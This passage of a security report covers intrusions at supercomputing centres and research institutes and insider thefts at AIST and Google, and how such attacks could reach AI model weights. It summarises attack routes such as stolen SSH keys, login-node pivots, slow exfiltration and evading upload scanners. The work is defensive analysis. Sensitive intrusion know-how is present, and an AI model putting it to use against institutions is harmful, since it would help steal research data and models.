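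Some people suspected that the intruders wanted research on Covid-19, which several of the centres were working on. Kranzlmüller doubted this because LRZ had no major coronavirus projects at the time of the first intrusions, the data would have been hard for outsiders to use, and scientists publish such results anyway. He also saw no proof of mining, while Davenport suspected that the mining was camouflage. Kranzlmüller saw no evidence for a Chinese origin either. Some logins came from computers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and on a Chinese research network, but these computers had probably been hacked too.

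Cryptocurrency mining is the best-supported motive where investigators found mining software, but it does not explain the intrusions at Edinburgh or Bath. Criminals may not have started mining there before the centres shut down. Whatever their motive, the intruders had access that would also have let them steal data.

### The same route to model weights

An intruder who followed these steps today could reach a language model's checkpoints. Login nodes need access to the shared file system, and on many systems the storage servers rely on the login node to identify the user requesting a file. Anyone with administrator rights on that node can therefore pose as any user. An intruder who has stolen the key of someone on the model's team doesn't need administrator rights, since that person's account can already read the checkpoints.

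Kranzlmüller said that LRZ would notice at once if someone moved large amounts of data out without arranging it with the scientists concerned. This would help against a thief who copied the data quickly. But a transfer at ten megabits per second would hardly stand out at a supercomputing centre, and at that rate it takes about 31 hours to copy the 140-gigabyte weights of a model like Apertus. His argument that outsiders could not use the stolen data does not apply to model weights, which run on standard software, but his point about publication does apply to most state-backed developers' finished models.

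Of the affected centres, CSCS later trained Apertus, and Jülich trained Teuken, a seven-billion-parameter model for European languages that the German government funded through the OpenGPT-X project. Barcelona trained ALIA and EuroLLM, but it is unconfirmed whether the 2020 attacks reached Barcelona. The developers published all of these models in 2024 or later, so the 2020 intruders cannot have taken them. CSCS and Barcelona had also installed new supercomputers by then. The Teuken team trained its model on JUWELS, one of the machines Jülich had shut down, but used a section with AI chips that opened only after the attack.

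### New login rules and NIST's four zones

The centres first cancelled credentials. LRZ invalidated every user's password and keys, and planned to reopen its system only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. so that staff could watch it. ARCHER began to require both a password and a key with a passphrase. This was safer, but an intruder who records what a user types can capture both the password and the passphrase.

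The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) went further and banned SSH keys altogether when it reopened two machines in June 2020, which stopped researchers from running automated work. It brought the keys back in August with a second factor, a continually changing code from an app or a small device (KIT, 2020). Users have to enter a code at most once an hour. For programs that run unattended, such as overnight transfers, KIT allows keys without a code, but each key can run only one command, which staff must approve first, so a thief who steals one can only repeat that command.

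CSCS later adopted a second factor too, and replaced permanent keys with ones that expire after 24 hours. An intruder who finds such a key in a user's files has at most a day to use it. The expiry also protects the centre when a key is stolen elsewhere and nobody reports it, as often happened in 2020. Neither measure stops an intruder who controls a researcher's laptop and waits for the researcher to log in.

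The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on supercomputer security in February 2024. The guidance divides a supercomputer into four zones so that the owner can protect each one suitably and limit the connections between them.

| Zone | What it contains | Who or what needs to connect |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, file-transfer servers, web portals | Users, over the internet |
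| Management | Servers that control accounts, software and the scheduler | Administrators |
| Computing | Compute nodes and their fast network | Users' jobs |
| Data storage | Shared file systems | Login nodes, transfer servers and compute nodes |

Strict separation of the management zone would have made the Fugaku intrusion much harder. It would have done less to stop the 2020 attackers, who entered through the access zone as apparently legitimate users. Researchers need to reach their files from the access zone, so a centre cannot cut that zone off from storage. The centre can encrypt checkpoints or store them where only the training job can read them, but both measures slow down the model's own team. NIST's guidance is also voluntary for foreign centres.

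Centres have become quicker to react to software flaws. On 29 April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that lets an ordinary Linux user become administrator, which is the same kind of help that the intruders needed in 2020. It affected every mainstream version of Linux built since 2017. Attack code was already public, and no supplier had yet released a corrected version, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. Several centres closed their login nodes within a day or so:

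- EPFL, one of the developers of Apertus, closed the login nodes of its own clusters but let running jobs continue, as EPFL's *Security Incident* (2026) explained.
- Heidelberg closed those of its Helix machine and had resolved the problem by the afternoon of 30 April, according to Heidelberg University's *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability*.
- In Japan, the operators of TSUBAME4 reopened their login nodes after about 18 hours, according to Science Tokyo's *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026).

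In 2020 the centres closed only after intruders had got in, and many stayed closed for weeks. Centres now close sooner, which may be necessary. A researcher found the Linux flaw Copy Fail with the help of AI, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). If AI makes such flaws easier to find, centres will have to make these early closures more often. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel locked down its clusters over newly disclosed flaws in early July and found no sign of a breach (VUB, 2026).

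### The 2026 breaches in South Africa, Singapore and Tokyo

Security has improved unevenly since the 2020 break-ins. Lengau, South Africa's main research supercomputer, opened in 2016. On 25 May 2026 its users noticed that it was running slowly. Its operator, the Centre for High Performance Computing, restored the compute nodes to their original state and reopened the machine before finding the cause. MyBroadband's *South Africa's flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026) reports that intruders broke in again on 30 May and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The centre told users that the intruders had probably also obtained passwords, private keys and stored data. Its parent body, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, later said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised research data, as The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline* also reported.

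Blade Nzimande, the science minister, attributed the breach to "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system". Some parts were ageing and their manufacturers no longer fully supported them (Mzekandaba, *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed*, 2026). Bath had the same problem with Balena in 2020. Age may explain why a known flaw stays unfixed, but it is a poorer excuse for weak login rules, since Karlsruhe added a second login factor to existing machines within weeks. The planned repairs include tighter control of administrators' accounts, better separation of networks and monitoring for unusual jobs. South Africa expects to finish installing a replacement by March 2027 (w.media, *Crypto-mining attack hits Lengau supercomputer as South Africa readies upgrade*, 2026).

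Lengau probably did not hold valuable weights. Only nine of its nearly 1,400 nodes have AI chips, and those chips are a 2017 design, so it could not have trained a large language model in any reasonable time. The stolen private keys may be more valuable, if they give access to accounts on better machines elsewhere.

Someone broke into ASPIRE 2A at Singapore's national supercomputing centre three days before users noticed the trouble at Lengau. Tan See Leng, the responsible minister, said investigators had found no evidence that data had left the system. He declined to publish the full report because it might help attackers (Tan, 2026, *Written reply to PQ on Release of investigation reports into cybersecurity incidents*). No public evidence links the two breaches to each other, or either one to Copy Fail. The Singapore centre made all ASPIRE 2A users replace their passwords and SSH keys in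 June, but began monthly updates of the login nodes only in August (NSCC, 2026). It had meanwhile become a more attractive target, because on 8 June it launched ASPIRE 2B, which can train AI models previously too large to train in Singapore (Abu Hassan, 2026, *Singapore Launches Aspire 2B Supercomputer To Advance AI, Climate Research*).

A breach at the University of Tokyo resembles those of 2020 more closely, though it was much smaller. In March 2026 the university disclosed that an intruder had entered a laboratory's research server with the credentials of an outside research collaborator, according to Botcrawl's *University of Tokyo Data Breach Confirmed After Attackers Use Stolen Researcher Credentials* (2026). The intruder had first broken into a server that the collaborator used elsewhere. The university had not confirmed any leak of sensitive data, according to AcademicJobs' *Deciphering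 the University of Tokyo Research Server Intrusion* (2026).

One of the university's supercomputing facilities already had rules to prevent this kind of theft. In April 2026, the university's institute for solid-state physics reminded users to protect their private keys with a passphrase and never to store them on the supercomputer (ISSP, 2026). But a centre's rules cover only its own machines, and researchers often copy a model to a laboratory server to test or adapt it.

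## State-linked intrusions at public research institutes in Australia, Japan and South Korea

Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the 2020 break-ins, but officials and security experts have linked several other intrusions at public research institutes to foreign governments. Useful public records exist for intrusions at four institutes: the Australian National University (ANU), Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) and the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA). Intruders got into all four between 2017 and 2023. At ANU, AIST and JAXA, they took or read emails, staff records and other office data. KAERI was still investigating its losses when it confirmed the break-in. None of the four reported losing an AI model. The evidence of state involvement varies. Australia's domestic intelligence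 chief has said a country was behind the ANU intrusion, while no government has publicly blamed anyone for the one at AIST.

### The Australian National University, 2018

The intruder got into ANU with an email to a senior staff member, which SBS's *Report finds hackers targeted ANU student data* dates to 9 November 2018. The recipient only previewed the message, but code in it still sent their login details to outside web addresses. iTnews' *ANU hackers built 'shadow ecosystem' to stay hidden for six weeks* reports that the intruder used these details to enter a web server, then moved to an old server that hosted trial software and was due for removal in late 2019. That server was connected to much of the university's network. Over two days the intruder set it up to record passwords and attack other machines.

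The intruder targeted the systems that held staff, student and financial records. They broke into the personnel database through a previously unknown flaw and copied data with custom software that kept the details out of ANU's logs, according to The Canberra Times. They also sent out a map of the network in three emails through an old mail server, as Bushell-Embling reported in *ANU outlines "shockingly sophisticated" cyber attack* (2019).

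ANU interrupted the intruder twice without realising how large the operation was. A routine firewall change cut off the intruder's first base. The intruder took a fortnight to get back in, through an old computer outside the firewall, and then sent phishing emails to 40 staff with special access rights. A few gave away their passwords. Others in the IT department recognised the emails and shut down the second base, but they treated the attack as an isolated incident.

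The Australian National University (ANU) estimated that the intruder spent about six weeks on its network, but staff did not find the first signs until April 2019, during a planned search for intruders. They discovered the data theft on 17 May, 27 weeks after the first email. ANU was still improving its security after a separate breach, covered in CyberScoop's *Chinese-linked hackers breached top Australian defense university, report says* and made public in July 2018, when the second intruder arrived.

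At first ANU assumed it had lost 19 years of records on about 200,000 people. It later estimated that the intruder had taken little more than would fit on a CD, or about 700 megabytes. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on how long the copying lasted and on incomplete data-flow figures. The weights of a model like Apertus take up 140 gigabytes, 200 times the estimated amount. ANU found no evidence that the intruder had opened or shown any interest in research files.

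ANU did not name a culprit. Unnamed intelligence officials told Australian newspapers that China was the main suspect, partly because few countries had the skill to stay hidden for so long, but they presented no evidence, according to Technology Decisions' *China suspected in ANU data breach*. Michael Shoebridge of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also suspected China. He argued that criminals had easier sources of personal data, while a foreign intelligence service could use the records to put pressure on graduates who later worked for the government. ANU did not find the data for sale, which fits this explanation, but criminals might have found the confusingly labelled records hard to use.

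In March 2021 Mike Burgess, the head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), told senators that he knew who was responsible for the cyber attack on the Australian National University (ANU) but would not name them publicly. The Canberra Times' *ANU cyber attack culprit unlikely to be named* reported that he had confirmed a country was behind the attack. Nobody had told ANU which one. Burgess had access to secret intelligence, so his statement is the best public evidence that a state was involved, but it isn't evidence that the state was China.

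### AIST, 2017 to 2018

AIST employs about 2,300 researchers in some 50 research units. In February 2018 it discovered an intruder in its email and internal systems. *産総研の情報システムに対する不正なアクセスに関する報告* (2018), AIST's report on the intrusion, gives more technical detail than the other three institutes have published about theirs. In August 2018 AIST opened ABCI, a supercomputer for AI on which Japanese teams have since trained language models. AIST has also lost research data to an insider.

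AIST kept its email with an outside cloud provider, and staff could log in from anywhere with a login name and password. The intruder first entered an account on 27 October 2017. Within days they had the login names of all 8,000 or so accounts, probably copied through one of the first accounts they opened, and began guessing passwords for every one. Failed attempts peaked at 1.4 million in a day. A few dozen to a few hundred guesses per account were enough, because some staff had used runs of neighbouring keys as passwords. A contractor noticed the guessing but twice wrongly told AIST that every attempt had failed. By the end of December the intruder had opened 100 accounts and had probably downloaded all the email in 83 of them.

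The intruder tried the same passwords on AIST's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to reach internal systems from outside. This failed because the VPN also required a code from a small device. On 15 December the intruder found a way around the VPN through a software-development website that one research centre had put on a rented server outside AIST. The site could run commands on the centre's machines inside AIST. Those machines opened the connection to the site themselves, so the firewall treated it as ordinary outgoing traffic.

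From there the intruder needed only passwords that AIST and its contractors had stored insecurely. The intruder used one to get into a server that monitored electricity use, which AIST had connected to its management network without the usual access limits. The intruder probably found that password by searching a staff member's email. It was in an encrypted attachment, but an earlier email explained the rule for working out the key. On a contractor's server, the intruder then found unencrypted passwords for network equipment and for the staff directory. The intruder copied the directory, recovered some of the scrambled passwords in it and got into another 43 email accounts, most of them belonging to the IT department.

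AIST discovered the intrusion by chance on 6 February 2018, 102 days after the first login. A systems engineer checked the login history of their own email account and saw a login from an address at a Japanese university that they did not use. AIST then cut its internet connection and did not fully restore it until 1 April.

The intruder took or may have read 120 items of unpublished research, about 200 documents on joint research contracts and about 4,700 documents containing personal data. AIST counted 95 of the research items as leaked and 25 as possibly viewed. It said none belonged to its most confidential class and outsiders could make little use of them. The intruder also tried to copy data from two servers at another research centre but saw only folder names. AIST checked several hundred servers that held research data and found no record of access from the machines the intruder controlled.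 A few cheap storage devices had kept no records, but AIST said they held nothing important.

The report names no country, and its technical clues are ambiguous. The intruder used 155 internet addresses, 120 of them belonging to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They worked from Monday to Friday, between about 16:30 and 02:00 Japan time. Those hours are 15:30 to 01:00 in China and 08:30 to 18:00 in central Europe, so they look more like a European office day. But they also begin as Japanese staff start to go home, which would suit an intruder anywhere. AIST concluded that one person or a few people carried out the intrusion, probably for an organisation, which may or may not have been a state.

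### KAERI and JAXA

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) is a government-funded institute that researches reactors and nuclear fuel. Someone entered its internal network through a flaw in its VPN on 14 May 2021, a spokesperson said at a press conference reported by The Record (2021). KAERI discovered the breach on 31 May, according to CPO Magazine, and reported it to the government the same day. It denied the intrusion when a South Korean magazine asked about it, then apologised for the denial. SecurityWeek reported that when KAERI apologised, it was still investigating who was responsible and how much damage they had done.

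The case against North Korea started with one of the 13 internet addresses the intruders used. Verdict reported that the Seoul security company IssueMakersLab had traced it to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. This is a useful lead, but a shared or hijacked address can implicate the wrong group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean nuclear research center* (2021) lists North Korea as the suspected sponsor, but it states that KAERI removed the malicious code before it could run. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's admission that outsiders had reached its internal network.

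The JAXA intruder also came in through a VPN, very probably by exploiting a flaw that was already public. JAXA (2024) reported that the intruder then stole account details and used them to log in to the agency's Microsoft 365 service, which held documents and email. The intruder used several previously unknown malicious programs, which made the intrusion hard to detect. An outside organisation alerted JAXA in October 2023. The attack had begun about four months earlier, in June, according to Arab News Japan's *JAXA hit by cyberattacks even after countermeasures* (2024).

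JAXA confirmed that it had lost personal data and information about its work with other organisations. Its president, Hiroshi Yamakawa (2024), said in *JAXA President Monthly Press Conference July 2024* that the affected systems held no sensitive information on rockets or satellite operations. Attackers got in several more times in 2024, sometimes through previously unreported flaws, but JAXA said it lost no information in those intrusions. It did not say who was responsible for any of the attacks.

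### How governments assign blame

In January 2025, Japan's police and its national cybersecurity centre linked attacks on 210 Japanese targets since 2019 to MirrorFace, a group they believed had ties to the Chinese government, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Authorities Raise Alarm over China-Linked Cyberattacks*. Trend Micro's *MirrorFace(ミラーフェイス)とは* (2025) listed academic institutions among the targets and was later updated with activity the security company had observed in March 2025. The authorities based their conclusion on the choice of targets, the methods and the malware. The Japan News' *Chinese hacking group has launched over 200 cyberattacks on Japanese gov’t, firms* (2025) added that the code contained simplified Chinese characters.

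A government source told the newspaper that JAXA was one of the targets. MirrorFace had also been using VPN flaws against 37 organisations in aerospace, semiconductors and other industries since February 2023. Those attacks match the date and method of the JAXA intrusion, so MirrorFace is a likely culprit, but the authorities published no evidence connecting it to that break-in. Japan had already blamed a different group for attacks on JAXA and about 200 other organisations in 2016 and 2017. It believed that group had links to the Chinese military, according to Courthouse News' *Japan Says Chinese Military Likely Behind Cyberattacks*. According to Japan's IPA, a government technology agency, China replied that investigators should rely on sufficient evidence and avoid unjustified speculation.

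China makes similar accusations against the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that keeps the country's official time. According to the ministry, the NSA exploited a flaw in a foreign brand of phone in 2022 to steal data from staff, used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers in 2023, and then attacked its internal network with 42 tools. The United States has not confirmed this. In 2022 Chinese investigators also blamed the NSA for an intrusion at Northwestern Polytechnical University, a centre of aerospace and defence research in the same city. Part of their evidence was that nearly all the activity fell within American office hours.

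China's evidence is similar in kind to Japan's. An attacker's tools, working hours and choice of targets can point to a state, but a careful attacker can imitate another group's habits, and outsiders can rarely check the secret intelligence that might settle the matter. Both governments also have political reasons to accuse a rival. One can reasonably believe that both China and the United States spy on foreign research institutes and still be unsure about any single case.

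A state may be behind an intrusion even when the victim's government names no one. Australia's policy is to name attackers when doing so serves its interests, according to the Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018). That statement, published on 21 December 2018, just after the main ANU intrusion, blamed a group working for China's Ministry of State Security for commercial intellectual property theft. Three months later, Australia's signals intelligence agency privately concluded that the same ministry had attacked the country's parliament, and a secret report recommended keeping quiet to protect trade, according to iTnews' *China blamed for Australian parliament hack*. After a 2015 intrusion at its weather bureau, Australia blamed a foreign intelligence service but deliberately did not name the country, as DW's *Australia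 sees foreign hand in cyberbreach* (2016) reported.

### The four intrusions compared

The table places each intruder in the lowest of RAND's five attacker classes that seems to fit the staff, time and skill involved. These rough estimates are minimums, since a leading intelligence service may use low-effort methods against an easy target.

| Institute | Lowest RAND class that fits | Time to detection | Did large files leave? | Who blamed a state? |
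|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANU | Class 3: ANU's head estimated 10 to 15 skilled people | About 5 months to the first signs; 189 days to the discovery of the theft | Probably not; about 700 megabytes | ASIO's head, without naming the country; unnamed officials named China |
| AIST | Class 2 or 3: one person or a few people, over three months | 102 days | Possibly; all the email in 83 accounts | No government |
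| KAERI | Class 2 or 3, on little evidence | 17 days | Not established | A security company named a North Korean group |
| JAXA | Class 3: several unknown malicious programs | About 4 months | JAXA gave no volume | Police listed JAXA among a China-linked group's targets, according to a government source |

None of these intrusions clearly required the resources of RAND's two highest attacker classes. ANU comes closest, because the intruder had a previously unknown flaw to exploit and wrote custom software for the attack. AIST's email lacked multifactor login, a measure in RAND's lowest security level, and the intruder failed to get through the one gateway that had it. A state-backed developer could therefore block some state-linked intruders with ordinary measures if it applied them to every entry point.

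For weight theft, how long an intrusion goes undetected matters more than how much data is taken. The AIST intrusion went undetected for 102 days, long enough to copy the weights of a model like Apertus at about 0.13 megabits per second, a rate that few institutes would notice.

### What follows for AI developers

These cases are good evidence that capable intruders target public research institutes, get in and often stay for months. The institutes also had weaknesses that an AI developer could easily share. At AIST and JAXA, much of the stolen data was on an outside cloud service, where anyone with a valid password could download it without passing through the institute's firewall. Checkpoints in rented cloud storage are exposed in the same way, so the developer has to monitor the cloud provider's access records as well as its own network. AI teams also use development tools like the one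 the intruder used to get into AIST. If such a tool can start jobs on the machines that hold a model, someone who controls the tool can probably copy the model.

The evidence that states want these institutes' weights is much weaker. The ANU intruder ignored research. The AIST intruder tried to reach some research data but focused mostly on email and passwords. Language models were far less valuable in 2017 and 2018 than they are now, so intruders' lack of interest in them then is weak evidence of what intruders would look for in 2026.

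States seem to steal research when it is scarce and urgently needed. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen whom it accused of hacking American universities in 2020 to obtain Covid-19 research for China's Ministry of State Security. His lawyer said the police had the wrong man. If the accusation is true, it suggests a state might also try to steal an unreleased model with abilities it could not get elsewhere.

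Personal records like those at ANU could also help someone steal weights later. For example, employment and bank records from an AI institute would help a foreign intelligence service find staff who had access to a model and were in debt.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

An intrusion becomes public only if the victim notices it and somebody discloses it. IPA runs a rescue team for Japanese organisations that suspect state espionage. In the six months that covered most of the AIST intrusion, the team received 158 enquiries and gave direct help in 59 cases, according to IPA's *サイバーレスキュー隊（J-CRAT） 活動状況 [2017年度下半期]* (2018). It helped in another 127 cases over the following year, according to IPA's *サイバーレスキュー隊（J-CRAT） 活動状況 [2018 年度下半期]* (2019). Some of these were probably false alarms or failed attacks, but very few victims have published anything like AIST's report.

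Undetected and undisclosed intrusions could greatly outnumber the public cases. If institutes detected half of all intrusions and disclosed one in ten of those, there would be 20 intrusions for every public case, but nobody knows the real proportions. The most skilful operations are also the least likely to become public, so state intruders are probably more capable than the public cases suggest.

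The record may exaggerate how often attacks succeed, however, because institutes rarely publish reports on failed attacks. The Japanese authorities included attempts as well as successes in their 210 MirrorFace cases, and most involved no confirmed leak. A leak can go unconfirmed because the victim kept poor records, but the figure still helps offset the bias in the four cases, which were chosen because the intruders got in.

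Disclosure rules probably also affect which kinds of theft become known. Many countries require organisations to report serious losses of personal data, and ANU dealt with Australia's privacy regulator before it announced its breach. A model checkpoint usually contains no staff or student records, so an institute that lost only a checkpoint might have no legal duty to tell the public. Thefts of weights could therefore become known less often than thefts of personal data, even if both were equally common.

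## Insider theft and staff vetting: the AIST and Google cases

Two months after AIST discovered the intruder in its email system, one of its own senior researchers emailed confidential data to a company in China. A Tokyo court convicted him in 2025. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers in 2022 and 2023, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. Neither man took model weights, but both had permission to see what they took, so a better firewall or login system would not have stopped them. An institute that holds weights has to decide how many people may copy them, and the law limits what it can ask about those people.

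### The AIST researcher

Quan Hengdao, a Chinese chemist, worked on fluorine compounds. California Insider's *Chinese researcher convicted in Japan for leaking tech secrets to Chinese firm* describes them as replacements for sulfur hexafluoride, a gas that insulates electrical equipment and strongly warms the climate if it escapes. He allegedly emailed research data on the compounds to a Chinese company on 13 April 2018, according to ANI's *Japan*.

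Police arrested him on 15 June 2023, more than five years after the email. Investigations like this can take years, so the gap doesn't show how long AIST took to notice. On 25 February 2025 the Tokyo District Court gave him a suspended prison sentence of two and a half years and fined him 2 million yen (about $13,300).

The court convicted him under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which protects information only if it is useful, not publicly known and managed as a secret by its owner. The conviction therefore implies that AIST had rules restricting the data and that he broke them.

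It is less clear what AIST required staff to declare about outside work. DW's *Japan* (2023), relying on an investigation by the Sankei newspaper, reported that Quan joined the institute in April 2002 and became a professor at a Beijing university in 2006. Chemistry World reported that he held both posts at once and was suspected of belonging to the Thousand Talents programme, through which the Chinese government recruits scientists working abroad. It is not publicly known whether AIST had approved the second post. National rules were looser then. The Japanese government adopted its policy of asking researchers to disclose foreign posts and funding in 2021. Since May 2022, an institute has also needed a licence to share export-controlled technology with a colleague in Japan who is under strong foreign influence, for example through a contract with a foreign government or university.

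### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates his first upload to a personal account to 21 May 2022 and the last of the main series to 2 May 2023. Google discovered these uploads around 29 December 2023, about 587 days after the first. The outside intruder at AIST went undetected for less than a fifth of that time.

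Published counts of what he took differ because they measure different things. The first indictment, in March 2024, alleged that he took more than 500 files, and the second alleged more than 1,000. The Wire China, which covered the trial, counted more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. Prosecutors argued that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the secrets filled more than 2,000 pages and described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine.

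Google had several controls that could have caught him:

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Software that checks uploads for confidential material | Ding pasted text into a notes program and saved it as PDFs, which removed the author and folder details that the software looked for |
| An alert when an employee's badge and computer are in different places | An intern scanned his badge in California on three days in December 2023 while he was in China, and Google did not notice the mismatch |
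| Interviews about suspicious uploads | On 8 December 2023 an investigator asked Ding about 66 recent files, accepted his signed statement that he had deleted them and closed the case |
| Logs of file transfers | The logs held evidence of the earlier uploads, but Google found it only after an outsider reported Ding's other job |

The last two failures were the most avoidable. By 8 December Google had a suspect and a record of his past activity, but it took another three weeks to find the 1,000 earlier files. The outsider's tip was about a talk in Beijing on 24 November, where Ding had presented himself as the head of a startup. By the time Google received the tip, he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China for 7 January. The FBI searched his house on 6 January.

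Google's security staff testified that one of their systems recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. Picking out one employee's notes from that many events is hard. A public institute with a few hundred staff has far less activity to monitor, which is an advantage if it has someone to monitor it.

The jury found Ding guilty on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge but upheld the theft convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, and he thought the evidence suggested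 only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gave the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

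### What the thefts show about access to weights

Neither method would work for a large model. Email systems reject attachments far smaller than a model like Apertus, which is 140 gigabytes, and nobody can paste a weight file into a notes program. An insider would need a file transfer, a cloud storage account or a portable drive. One transfer of that size should be easier to spot than a thousand short documents, though less so at an institute that moves large files every day.

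Stolen weights would also be easier to use than stolen design documents. A defence expert at Ding's trial thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of Google's system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone, but replied that they would let him skip much of the design work. Weights can be used without this engineering, so an institute would have less time to limit the damage after a theft.

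The prosecution and defence disagreed at trial about how many people had access to the trade secrets. According to the indictment, Google restricted them to employees whose jobs required them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that the defence argued more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. The jury evidently accepted that Google had taken reasonable protective measures, since the law requires this for a conviction. But measures that satisfy a court can still leave a document open to far more people than need it, and the same could be true of a model checkpoint in a folder that a whole department can read.

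### What vetting consists of

Vetting means checking whether someone is suitable for a position of trust. It usually combines several checks:

- **Identity and history:** whether applicants are who they say they are, may work in the country and have the jobs and degrees they list.
- **Criminal record:** past convictions, as far as the law allows the employer to see them.
- **Foreign ties:** second jobs, funding, companies and close relatives abroad whom a government could threaten.
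- **Finances:** heavy debts or unexplained income, which can make a person easier to bribe.
- **Continuing review:** repeating the checks after hiring and asking about new jobs, funding and travel.

Checks at hiring would probably have missed both men. Quan took up his Beijing post four years after he joined AIST. Ding's first known contact with a recruiter in China was in August 2020, more than a year after he started at Google. AIST could have known in 2002 that Quan had studied at a Chinese university with defence links, but many scientists with that background never steal anything.

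Continuing review had a better chance of detecting the two men's outside ties. By 2018 Quan had been a professor in Beijing for 12 years. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there on behalf of a company that had offered him a senior job. But a review that relies on honest answers could have missed this, since Ding told Google's investigator that he had no other job. A search of public sources could have contradicted him, because the startup programme behind the Beijing event had published his biography two weeks earlier. Even then, the search would have found it about seven months after he finished the main series of uploads.

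### What public institutes may lawfully check

A Japanese law that took effect in May 2025 created a security clearance for economic-security information. Ministries can designate sensitive government information about critical infrastructure and supply chains, and only people who have passed an assessment may handle it. With the person's consent, the government checks for links to espionage or terrorism and reviews their criminal record, past mishandling of information, drug and alcohol use, mental health, finances and the nationality of close family members. A clearance lasts up to ten years, and leaking designated information is punishable by up to five years in prison.

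This clearance is of little use for an ordinary public language model. An institute can't request it for staff who handle weights that no ministry has designated, and the law forbids employers to use the results for other purposes. The institute can still ask staff to declare outside jobs and funding, require them to get permission for both, and restrict access by contract. It generally needs a person's consent to collect their criminal record, and labour law forbids it to give employees worse working conditions because of their nationality.

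Since 2025, the Japanese government has also been introducing research-security checks for sensitive projects it funds. Institutes are expected to compare researchers' declarations with public information about their posts, funding and collaborators. The checks are much lighter than a security clearance, but they cover the kind of tie that Quan had.

British institutes can do more on their own. An ordinary employer can run checks similar to the government's baseline standard for its staff and contractors, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions (those recent or serious enough that a person must still disclose them). Higher clearances, which examine finances and foreign ties, need a government sponsor. Researchers from many countries also need a government certificate before they can work on certain sensitive technologies, though citizens of the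 EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and a few other places are exempt. The immigration rules therefore let the state treat some nationalities differently, but an institute that rejected all Chinese applicants on its own initiative would probably break the Equality Act, which counts nationality as part of race.

Each EU country runs its own security clearances, mostly for classified information. The General Data Protection Regulation lets an employer process criminal records only under official control or where a specific law authorises it, so a university in one member state may be able to ask for a criminal record certificate when its partner in another cannot. A consortium like EuroLLM would therefore find it difficult to apply a single vetting standard. The EU's 2024 recommendation on research security encourages institutions to assess the risks of partnerships and appointments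 while avoiding discrimination, but it is not binding.

South Korea strictly protects some technologies but tightly limits background checks. Organisations that hold government-designated national core technology must control access to it and manage the departure of key staff. The National Intelligence Service can investigate people who will handle state secrets, but ordinary employers have no general right to see criminal records, which privacy law treats as sensitive data. The Labour Standards Act also bans discrimination by nationality in working conditions.

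In all four places, the most thorough checks are tied to state secrets or government posts, and most state-backed models involve neither. A developer can usually verify a researcher's identity, ask about outside interests and monitor its own systems, but it usually cannot investigate the researcher's debts or relatives.

### The China Initiative and the case against heavier vetting

Heavier vetting could drive away some of an institute's best staff. AI researchers are in demand, and a foreign specialist who faces months of questions about relatives can take a job elsewhere. A national project that hires only citizens would have a smaller pool of talent and might build a worse model.

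Vetting for foreign ties can also turn into suspicion of an ethnic group. The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage. According to the American Institute of Physics, some of its cases against scientists accused them only of concealing ties to Chinese institutions, not of theft. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee of defrauding NASA by not disclosing such a tie, but a judge acquitted him in 2021. The Wire China describes the prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. Such suspicion predates the initiative. In 1999 the government charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts and later dropped all but one.

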